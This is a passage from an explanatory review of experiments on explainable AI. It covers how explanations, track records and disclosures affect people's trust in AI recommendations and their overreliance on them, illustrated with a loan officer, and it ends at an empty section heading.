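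Explanations can lower trust in a good system as well as in a poor one, where lower trust may be justified. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with three classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of them. With the 76% classifier, nonsensical explanations lowered trust while faithful ones made no significant difference, so participants seem to have noticed the nonsense. But trust in the 97% classifier fell when explanations were added, even faithful ones. The researchers suspect that people expected human-like reasoning, whereas the faithful explanations showed statistical patterns. A loan officer might likewise lose trust in a model if a faithful explanation showed that it used the time of day someone applied, even if that did help to predict defaults.

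Two more recent experiments found that explanations increased trust, but their results differ on whether a feeling of understanding accounts for the increase. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 participants saw explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language. Trust scores were higher with explanations in all three formats, and the differences between formats could have been due to chance. Yet participants' ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not consistently rise. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), text written by a language model to explain technical charts raised both trust and the feeling of understanding, and the increase in the feeling of understanding statistically accounted for at least part of the increase in trust. This was perceived understanding, which may not match how well people actually understood.

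People may trust a system more when they can explore how it decides than when they are given a fixed text. Participants in the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reported substantially more trust when they could interact with counterfactual explanations than when they saw static ones. Sunny (2025), in *Trust in Transparency*, let seven people submit invented loan applications and change the details. One noticed that the system approved an income of 30,000 and refused 25,000, and Sunny concluded that this kind of consistency helped build trust. Seven people, recruited from the researcher's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends, are too few to establish much, but someone who has tested a rule will plausibly have more confidence in it than someone who has only read about it.

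### Explanations compared with a track record

People can also decide whether to trust a system by seeing how often it is right. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants.

The participants read about couples who had met through speed dating, including their ages, their ratings of each other and how similar their interests were. They estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. Then they went through the same couples again, saw an AI system's prediction for each, and could revise their own estimate.

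Ahn and colleagues randomly divided participants into six groups. Two groups saw only the prediction, two also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, and two saw a chart of the factors behind that particular prediction. Half the groups also learned after each answer whether the couple had gone on a second date.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

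weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's prediction)

If someone first estimates 30%, sees that the AI predicts 70% and changes their estimate to 40%, the weight of advice is (30 − 40) / (30 − 70), or 0.25. A person who ignores the AI scores 0 and one who adopts its prediction scores 1. Ahn and colleagues call this score behavioural trust, but it measures reliance.

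The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each effect, in standard deviations. If an interval includes zero, the experiment could not rule out that there was no effect.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the outcome | 0.163 to 0.443 | 0.103 to 0.439 |
| Chart of the model overall | 0.009 to 0.289 | −0.078 to 0.257 |
| Chart for each prediction | −0.004 to 0.273 | −0.030 to 0.304 |

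Learning the outcomes clearly increased reliance in both experiments. Both charts probably increased it a little, since each had a positive effect when the researchers combined the experiments. But that result depended on which cases they excluded because the participant's first estimate was already close to the AI's. Before collecting the data, Ahn and colleagues had predicted that all three kinds of information would increase trust.

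All four intervals for the charts fall below 0.4, the difference that Atf and Lewis's correlation would imply. The comparison is rough because most of their studies used questionnaires, while this one measured behaviour. The gap may mean that explanations affect what people say about a system more than how they use it.

Learning outcomes could also make people less willing to follow the AI. In an exploratory analysis, people who knew the AI had led them to a worse estimate relied on it less when making an estimate for the next couple. Some of this was an overreaction. Even a very good system will sometimes be wrong, and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes losing trust after a single failure as irrational. Still, reliance that responds to errors is at least connected to how well the system works.

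No later study seems to have tested explanations directly against outcome feedback. The more recent experiments described above compared explanations with no explanations, or one kind of explanation with another. The evidence for the advantage of outcome feedback therefore comes from one task and one style of chart. Many people find that kind of chart hard to read, and a clear counterfactual explanation might have done better.

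A track record is also harder to provide for loans than for dates, because a borrower may take years to default and the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The loan officer would therefore be slow to learn which of the system's approvals were mistaken, and would learn of hardly any of its mistaken refusals.

### The promise of openness

Some disclosures may raise trust before anyone reads them. Ashoori and Weisz (2019, *In AI We Trust?*) asked 320 people to read short descriptions of decision processes and rate their trust in each process from 1 to 4. Each person read about one AI system for planning meals and another for setting prison sentences, where the AI either helped with the decision or made it alone. The descriptions also differed in which information would be disclosed.

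| Information the description promised | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model reaches its decisions | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| How developers trained and tested the model | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Decisions about other people | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| The model's confidence | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The difference for confidence could be due to chance. The first two differences are fairly large for this scale. By comparison, participants rated the meal planner at 2.4 and the sentencing system at 2.0, so the promise of information about training and testing affected ratings about as much as whether the system was for meal planning or sentencing.

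However, participants in this study only read that information about the model's training would be available. They never saw the information or a model, so their ratings can't show how they would have reacted to the contents, which might have reassured or alarmed them. One of the four questions in the trust scale also asked whether the decision maker needed more information about how the model was trained and tested. People who had just read that this information would be available had an obvious reason to answer differently. That question can't explain the whole effect, because participants also liked the process more and considered it more technically competent.

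The descriptions without disclosure stated outright that no information would be made available, and one participant wrote that this "makes me think they are hiding something". Distrust of secrecy may therefore explain part of the difference. A bank that had never mentioned its training data might not face the same reaction, so it might gain less by publishing it than these numbers suggest.

Trust can also depend on who built the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that estimated their personal carbon footprints. The tool came with a thorough account of its data sources, methods and limits. Participants appreciated this, but they trusted the tool mostly because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking to profit from it.

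### How much to explain

More information is not always better, especially for people who have just had bad news. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied students on an online course who graded one another's work, with an algorithm that turned their marks into a final grade. WARC, a marketing research service, traces the study to an earlier class Kizilcec had taken. The professor received many complaints after explaining that he would use an algorithm to correct for differences between markers.

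Kizilcec compared three levels of transparency. Some students received little information about how the algorithm worked, some received an explanation of the procedure, and some received the explanation and further information about the outcome. Students who got a lower grade than they had expected trusted the system less when they received little information. The explanation restored their trust, but the further information eroded it again. Students who got roughly the grade they expected trusted the system about equally at every level.

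If loans work the same way, explanations matter mostly to applicants the bank refuses. An approved applicant has little reason to read the letter closely. This might also help explain why average effects are small, since many experiments ask people to judge cases that don't affect them, so they have no disappointment to make sense of.

The finding that too much information backfires is less certain. WARC reports a sample of 103 students, or about 34 for each version of the explanation, and only some of those were disappointed with their grade. The fullest version also differed from the middle one in both the kind and the amount of information. More detail about an outcome may give a student new grounds to dispute it, which is a different problem from having too much to read. If length is the problem, a bank should shorten its letters. But if the details give applicants good reason to object,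 leaving them out would protect the bank's reputation but harm the applicants.

Other experiments do not show a single right amount of explanation. Reinhard and colleagues cite one in which denser explanations left people feeling overloaded, and another in which longer justifications worked best for film recommendations.

### What trust ratings miss

Studies disagree partly because they measure trust differently. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that some researchers asked people whether they trusted the AI in general, some whether they trusted it to do a particular job, such as grading injuries, and some whether the explanations had increased their trust. Someone could say that the explanations increased their trust and still not trust the AI in general. One study inferred trust from behaviour instead.

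Even when researchers ask a consistent question, the answers can favour the worse design. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw explanations, which were photographs of similar meals for half of the questions and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half.

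Explanations raised the average trust rating from 3.17 to 3.56 out of 5. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists than with the similar meals, and 65% picked the ingredient lists when asked to choose between them. But the ingredient lists also made participants worse at noticing errors.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
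| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so the last row means people followed 37% of the wrong recommendations when they saw similar meals and 52% when they saw ingredients. A company that chose its explanations by trust ratings would have picked the ingredients version, which led to more overreliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, in which people use the explanations to predict the AI's decisions without making any of their own. The 183 people in this separate group trusted the AI slightly more when its explanations showed similar meals, the opposite of what the decision-making group preferred. The researchers suggest that people pay closer attention to explanations when predicting the AI is their only task, whereas people with a decision to make can choose how much attention to give them. Both experiments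 were repeated with the same main results, but the decision-making group was small, with 65 people who saw explanations and 19 who saw only recommendations.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists call an explanation with no content placebic, after placebo pills. An example is a letter that reads "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval", which has the form of a reason but gives the applicant no new information. If trust ratings reflected what people had learned, a placebic explanation would not raise them.

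*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues with a system that recommended healthy choices. People considered the system more trustworthy when it gave explanations, and empty explanations increased trust as much as real ones. Other studies cited in the paper suggest that this effect has limits. In one, empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had. In another, people who saw meaningful heat maps differed in confidence from people who saw meaningless ones.

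Shymanski and colleagues ran their own experiment with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. After each practice question, one group got a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group read only that the correct age would bring the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

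The group with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the group with empty explanations and 2.9 for the group with none. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty. The study measured satisfaction, not trust, so it supports Eiband's result only indirectly. It also found no sign that empty explanations made people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did.

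An explanation can also be substantive but still support a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people exam-style questions with an AI's answers and explanations. The right answers came with sound explanations, and the wrong answers came with persuasive ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

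People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation itself. These ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones, but they gave less than a quarter of the ratings.

Every answer in this experiment had an explanation, so Fan and colleagues cannot show how much trust the explanations added. People might have trusted the wrong answers almost as much without them. But the ratings do show that people who judged an answer by its explanation could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Trust in wrong answers was also about a point higher on hard questions than on easy ones, and people are most likely to want advice on hard questions.

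## Why do people follow opaque systems without checking them?

When people follow an AI system without checking it, the reason often has little to do with its opacity. They may think highly of AI, want to save effort, have nothing to compare its answer with, or feel that errors are no longer their responsibility. Some decline an explanation when offered one. Other people reject good advice from an opaque system because they cannot see the reasons for it.

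### Bad advice and missed warnings

Researchers first studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where operators monitor machines that are nearly always right. Operators make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Sensemaking and AI*, Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) mention the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Wrong indications from the plane's flight directors, which show pilots how to steer, misled the pilots, although they had been trained to disregard the flight directors when speed readings were unreliable.

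The loan officer makes an error of commission if she refuses a good applicant because the system recommends refusal, and an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the system raised no warning. Overreliance scores count only the wrong recommendations that people follow, so they can miss problems that a system never mentions.

In older accounts, automation bias comes from excessive trust or limited attention. Romeo and Conti (2025), who reviewed 35 studies, found that it also depends on people's expertise, their knowledge of AI and how hard a recommendation is to verify.

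### The authority of the AI label

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment with real payments in which people relied too much on advice simply because they knew it came from an AI. They followed it even when it contradicted both the other information they had and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves and to third parties.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could take a guaranteed dollar and the contents of a box, or take only the box. Some read that an AI would predict their choice and that its prediction would determine what was in the box. Others read that a random wheel would determine it. Giving up the dollar made sense only for people who thought the AI could predict their choice. In the AI group, 41 of 100 people gave up the dollar, compared with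 26 of 100 in the wheel group.

However, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than those by an AI, so the label may work much like any other claim to expertise.

### Effort and time

Checking takes work, and people do more of it when they have more to gain. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), participants solved difficult mazes with an AI's answer in view. Each participant did some mazes for a bonus of one cent and others for 50 cents. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger.

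A more accurate system can make checking seem less worthwhile. If the bank's system is right 80% of the time, the officer finds one mistake in every five files she checks thoroughly. If it is right 98% of the time, she has to check 50 files to find one. Harvard Business School's AI Institute draws a similar lesson from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters. It says that decisions may not improve as much as the AI does, because the people using it have to stay attentive.

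Lack of time only partly explains why people follow opaque systems without checking them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy eliminated this pattern.

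### Nothing to check against

A loan officer can check a stated income against a payslip, but she can't look up whether a borrower will repay. In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people about small visual details they probably couldn't remember from films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always answer "I don't know".

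In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. Later experiments varied whether money was at stake and whether the AI's answer appeared on request or automatically.

| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Answer on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
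| Automatic answer, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Automatic answer, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". They consulted the AI for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and gave 16% correct answers instead of 11%. But they still lost about 6 cents per question on average, so most would have done better to say "I don't know" to every question.

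Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too harsh, because participants didn't know how bad it was, and asking an AI about films is often reasonable. The participants' confidence is harder to defend, since they had no way to verify the answers. The experiments didn't compare questions people could check with ones they couldn't, so they don't show how much being unable to check contributed.

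### Shared responsibility

People often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this also happens when people work with machines. In the study, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected, with red marks on the defects it had found.

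Participants moved a small window over blurred pictures to bring each part into focus, which let the researchers measure how much of each board people examined. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the fourth. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Those working after the robot missed about twice as many, 34% compared with 16%.

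These errors of omission happened even though both groups uncovered almost all of every board and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot searched just as much of each board but paid less attention. A bank that recorded only whether its officers had opened each document would miss this kind of lapse. People working after the robot may have felt less responsible, reasonably expected it to have found everything, or both, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

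Calling an AI a colleague might make this worse. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard et al., 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers by the consultancy BCG. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability to individual people and 8 points more to the AI.

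The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* gives a more cautious account of what appears to be the same study. Managers had 20 minutes to review up to five faulty documents, supposedly written by an AI tool, a human called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. Differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant, and were large only among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees", so the label alone may have little effect.

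### Choosing not to know

Some people avoid explanations because of what they might learn. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had online participants act as loan officers for a private US lender issuing real loans of $10,000. If a participant's response was randomly selected, it decided whether two borrowers would get the money.

In an experiment that Chan (2025) listed in a public registry as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, an AI classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow its recommendation and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. Before deciding, many could choose whether to see the AI's prediction, the explanation for it, or both. Chan planned for 2,500 participants, half of whom would get a bonus tied to repayment and half a bonus that did not depend on it. Altiorem's summary of *Preference for explainable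 AI* gives the amounts as $1.00 if the loan was repaid and a fixed $0.50.

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 draft of the paper. More than half therefore chose to decide without knowing the AI's reasons.

People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than people on fixed pay to look at the scores, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. In its summary, Altiorem reports this as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 45% of the fixed-pay group and about 54% of the other group avoided the explanation. The HBS AI Institute puts the gap at about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness.

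The effect faded when Chan framed the explanations as purely financial, and it nearly disappeared when the borrowers' profiles contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender. In one such version, described in the registry entry, the borrowers differed only in whether their phone numbers were odd or even. Participants seem more likely to have wanted to avoid learning that the AI had penalised a borrower for being female or non-White, which would have made it harder to follow a recommendation that paid them more, than to have simply disliked reading explanations. If they had simply disliked reading them, the effect should have remained.

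Learning that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. Altiorem's summary describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies that the share who did so rose from about 18% to 26%.

A second experiment showed that people can also undervalue an explanation by mistake. The AI had labelled a past loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because it could show that the AI had counted a harmless gap as a warning sign, yet participants offered 25.6% less for it. They offered 23.7% more only after the experimenters had explained the logic to them.

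Chan's experiment shows that people sometimes choose to leave a system opaque, though the participants were online recruits with a dollar at stake, and a bank's staff would have more to fear from an auditor. If a bank put an explanation behind a button on every loan file, officers paid by results might still leave it unopened in the very cases where it would reveal discrimination.

### Does opacity itself cause uncritical reliance?

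Testing this requires an experiment that gives some people an opaque system and others an open one. The studies of film questions and circuit boards did not make that comparison. The pressures in those studies, such as tiredness or feeling no responsibility, could also keep an officer from checking a fully readable scorecard.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) compared how people followed loan recommendations with and without explanations. Participants followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features had mattered, and 70.9% when they saw predicted outcomes. Neither kind of explanation reduced overreliance, and showing predicted outcomes seems to have increased it. Even without explanations, people followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, so they were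 not accepting everything.

Hiding a poor system's accuracy can lead people to rely on it too much. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they would have on their own, partly because they expected AI to be good at the task. Performance recovered when the researchers disclosed how effective the adviser was. A good adviser helped whether or not the researchers disclosed its quality.

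The best evidence that people follow opaque systems more readily than interpretable ones comes from a workplace, where doing so was mostly beneficial. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) examines how employees at a fashion company decided how many products to send to each shop. For some decisions, they had a simple algorithm that took a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For others, they had a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

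When demand seemed very uncertain, employees accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and made better decisions with it. Brown writes in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that employees invented reasons why the simple algorithm was wrong and overruled it, which led to more empty shelves and lower sales. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

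Employees also knew that their peers had helped to develop and test the opaque model, so opacity was not the only difference. The researchers attribute the model's acceptance to the combination of opacity and peer involvement. Someone who can't argue with a recommendation may still have a reason to accept it, such as a colleague's word that the system works.

Not knowing how often a system is wrong is a more plausible cause of uncritical reliance than not knowing how it works. A bank officer who knows that the system is wrong about one applicant in five has a reason to check its scores, even if she has no idea how it calculates them.

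### Rejecting advice without understanding it

People can also be too reluctant to use algorithms. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) credits Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey with identifying this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Many people remain sceptical of an algorithm that is sometimes wrong, even if it is clearly more accurate than a human expert. The fashion company's employees reacted this way to an algorithm they could read, so people can be averse to an algorithm even when it is not opaque. However, a suggestion given without reasons is easy to dismiss as a malfunction.

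Di Prisco and Dello Russo investigated when people accept or dismiss such suggestions. In their first study, 193 employed graduates solved four number puzzles. The first two had easy solutions in which the numbers kept rising. After the third, the researchers told half the participants that their answer was right and the other half that it was wrong, regardless of what they had written.

The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, _, 28, _. Adding 8 each time gives 20 and 36. Half the participants could also see an AI's suggestion and were told that the AI had been 70% accurate in earlier tests. The AI suggested 40 and 36, which broke the rising pattern, and gave no reasons.

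Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion, about a third rejected it without seriously trying to understand it. Another 38% tried to understand it, failed and rejected it. About 29% accepted it, but nearly nine in ten of them could not explain why it was right. People whose confidence was intact had 5.5 times the odds of rejecting it without seriously trying to understand it, while those who had just been told they were wrong had three times the odds of accepting it.

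These figures probably understate rejection. Another 39 people declined to open the suggestion at all, and the researchers left them out.

In the second study, 50 students thought aloud while solving the same puzzles. Those told they had got the third puzzle wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Eleven students accepted the answer, and seven of them had stopped looking for their own solution once they saw it. One described becoming "obsessed with finding the pattern". Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this shift from solving the puzzle to justifying the AI's answer "problematization pivoting".

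All 163 participants in the third study were told that their third answer was wrong, and then received one of three kinds of suggestion or none.

| Suggestion for the fourth puzzle | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75 seconds |
| Valid and familiar (16 and 44) | 90% | 88 seconds |
| Valid but unexpected (40 and 36) | 100% | 107 seconds |
| Wrong (48 and 36) | 65% | 118 seconds |

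People who saw the wrong suggestion took the longest and did the worst. Laziness therefore can't fully explain blind acceptance. Some people work hard on an AI's answer without ever comparing it with one of their own. A loan officer who has just approved a borrower who defaulted may be in a similar state of mind the next time the AI makes an odd recommendation.

All the suggestions in these studies were opaque, yet some people dismissed them at once and others accepted them without understanding them. Their response depended largely on whether they felt sure of their own reasoning. The studies don't show whether explaining the suggestions would have helped, because no group received explanations.

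### Are long experiments to blame?

Many experiments that find overreliance give participants 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) that people get tired and stop checking. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation, with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

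Participants became less careful during the single session. Overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points from the first five biographies to the last five, while the time spent on each fell from about 24 seconds to 10. This might reflect growing trust in the model instead of fatigue. Shorter sessions brought no clear improvement, and one analysis found more overreliance in them. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter format may have been just as tiresome. With only 47 participants, the study cannot settle whether shorter sessions help.

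Fatigue probably doesn't explain some of the other results, because Marcoccia and colleagues asked only six questions, and di Prisco and Dello Russo found blind acceptance on the fourth puzzle. Long runs of similar cases are also normal in some jobs. If a loan officer with forty files to clear grows careless by the thirtieth, the applicants whose files come last are harmed.

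## Do explanations help people catch the system's mistakes?

On average, explanations have so far done little to help people catch an AI system's mistakes. People make better decisions with AI advice than without it, but most of the improvement comes from the advice itself. Written explanations from language models often make people follow more of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations help more when the reader can check them quickly, which often takes some knowledge of the subject.

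### Accuracy with and without explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 papers. In each experiment, people made decisions that were either right or wrong. The table gives the differences in accuracy in standard deviations.

| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
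|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

A randomly chosen person given AI advice with an explanation would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without AI about 64% of the time. They would be more accurate than someone given AI advice without an explanation about 53% of the time, which is close to an even chance. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations to the advice would raise their average accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points.

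Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias. The risk is higher if, for example, researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups, or leave more than a tenth of participants out of the analysis. The effect of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Without the four high-risk experiments, the overall effect falls to 0.07, which could also be due to chance.

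The type of explanation didn't make a clear difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, so the same explanation might help with one decision and hinder another. Yet most of the disagreement between experiments came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the results were fairly consistent and the average effect was still only 0.10.

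Most of the explanations behind Haag's figures were post-hoc, so the results provide little evidence about models that people can read directly. Haag also measured only accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

### Following more and judging better

In the earlier example of a hundred loan decisions, an explanation raised the loan officer's accuracy only because she followed more recommendations, both right and wrong. A better explanation would help her tell which were right.

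| | No explanation | Follows more | Judges better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 10 points | 0 points | 45 points |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 77% | 86% |

The gap between the two rates shows how well she distinguishes good advice from bad. It falls to zero when she just follows the advice more often, although her accuracy still goes up by a point.

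The number of decisions she gets right is the system's 80, minus the right recommendations she rejects, plus the wrong ones she rejects. So she can beat the system only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones. Following more advice can bring her closer to 80% accuracy but never above it. If the bank keeps her in the process to catch errors, it needs an explanation that widens the gap between the number of wrong recommendations she rejects and the number of right ones. Researchers can detect this effect in an experiment only if they report results separately for right and wrong advice.

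### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments that did this. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

In the first, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph once with the AI's help and once without it. The AI was right about ten of the 12 for every participant.

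Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a now outdated OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations. It gave plausible reasons for diagnoses that a different model had made.

The table shows how much the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
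|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the written explanation therefore made people agree with the AI about 4.8 points more often when it was right and 6.5 points more often when it was wrong. It did not help them judge the AI's answers better. The added drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in overall accuracy between the four formats could be.

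Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability *p*, the written explanation changes accuracy, compared with the bare answer, by

4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*)

percentage points. At the 83% accuracy in the experiment, that is a gain of 2.9 points. The gain disappears when the AI is right about 58% of the time, and below that the explanation does harm. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less accurate AI, which is plausible if they have no way of knowing how accurate it is.

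The calculation also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but mistaking melanoma for a harmless mole can be fatal, while the opposite mistake may lead only to an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement from AI advice came from correctly recognising harmless moles.

The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case the AI labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation correctly described its two halves as mismatched. Participants could confirm this from the photograph, but to see that the conclusion was wrong, they also had to know that harmless moles can be lopsided. Checking each statement in an explanation does little to protect readers who can't tell whether the statements support the conclusion.

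Poor explanations were also persuasive. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, low-rated written explanations still raised accuracy more than low-rated heat maps or sets of similar images. Zewe reports in the MIT news office article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might have misled fewer people.

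### Family doctors

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They viewed 12 photographs, each showing one of 34 skin conditions, and entered up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. The AI was about 79% accurate.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. An answer alone raised it most, by about 26 points, and an answer with a written explanation raised it least, by 17.7. That difference could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that doctors need explanations to benefit from AI.

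Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that experience protected them, because they could test the AI's reasons against their own knowledge. This may be true, but the physicians were also rarely right on their own, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A doctor who switches from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. In the experiment with laypeople, who were right about 70% of the time on their own, following wrong advice would usually have lowered the score.

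The researchers also gave the harder task to 320 medical students to find out whether its difficulty explained the difference. The students were more often "deferential", meaning they gave no correct answers when the AI was wrong. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, because someone who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong would also count as deferential.

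The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Less skilled people may well rely more on AI, but they would be more likely to meet this definition of deferential even if they never looked at its answers.

Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a specialist, a benefit that an accuracy score for the first diagnosis would not measure.

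### Seeing the AI's answer first

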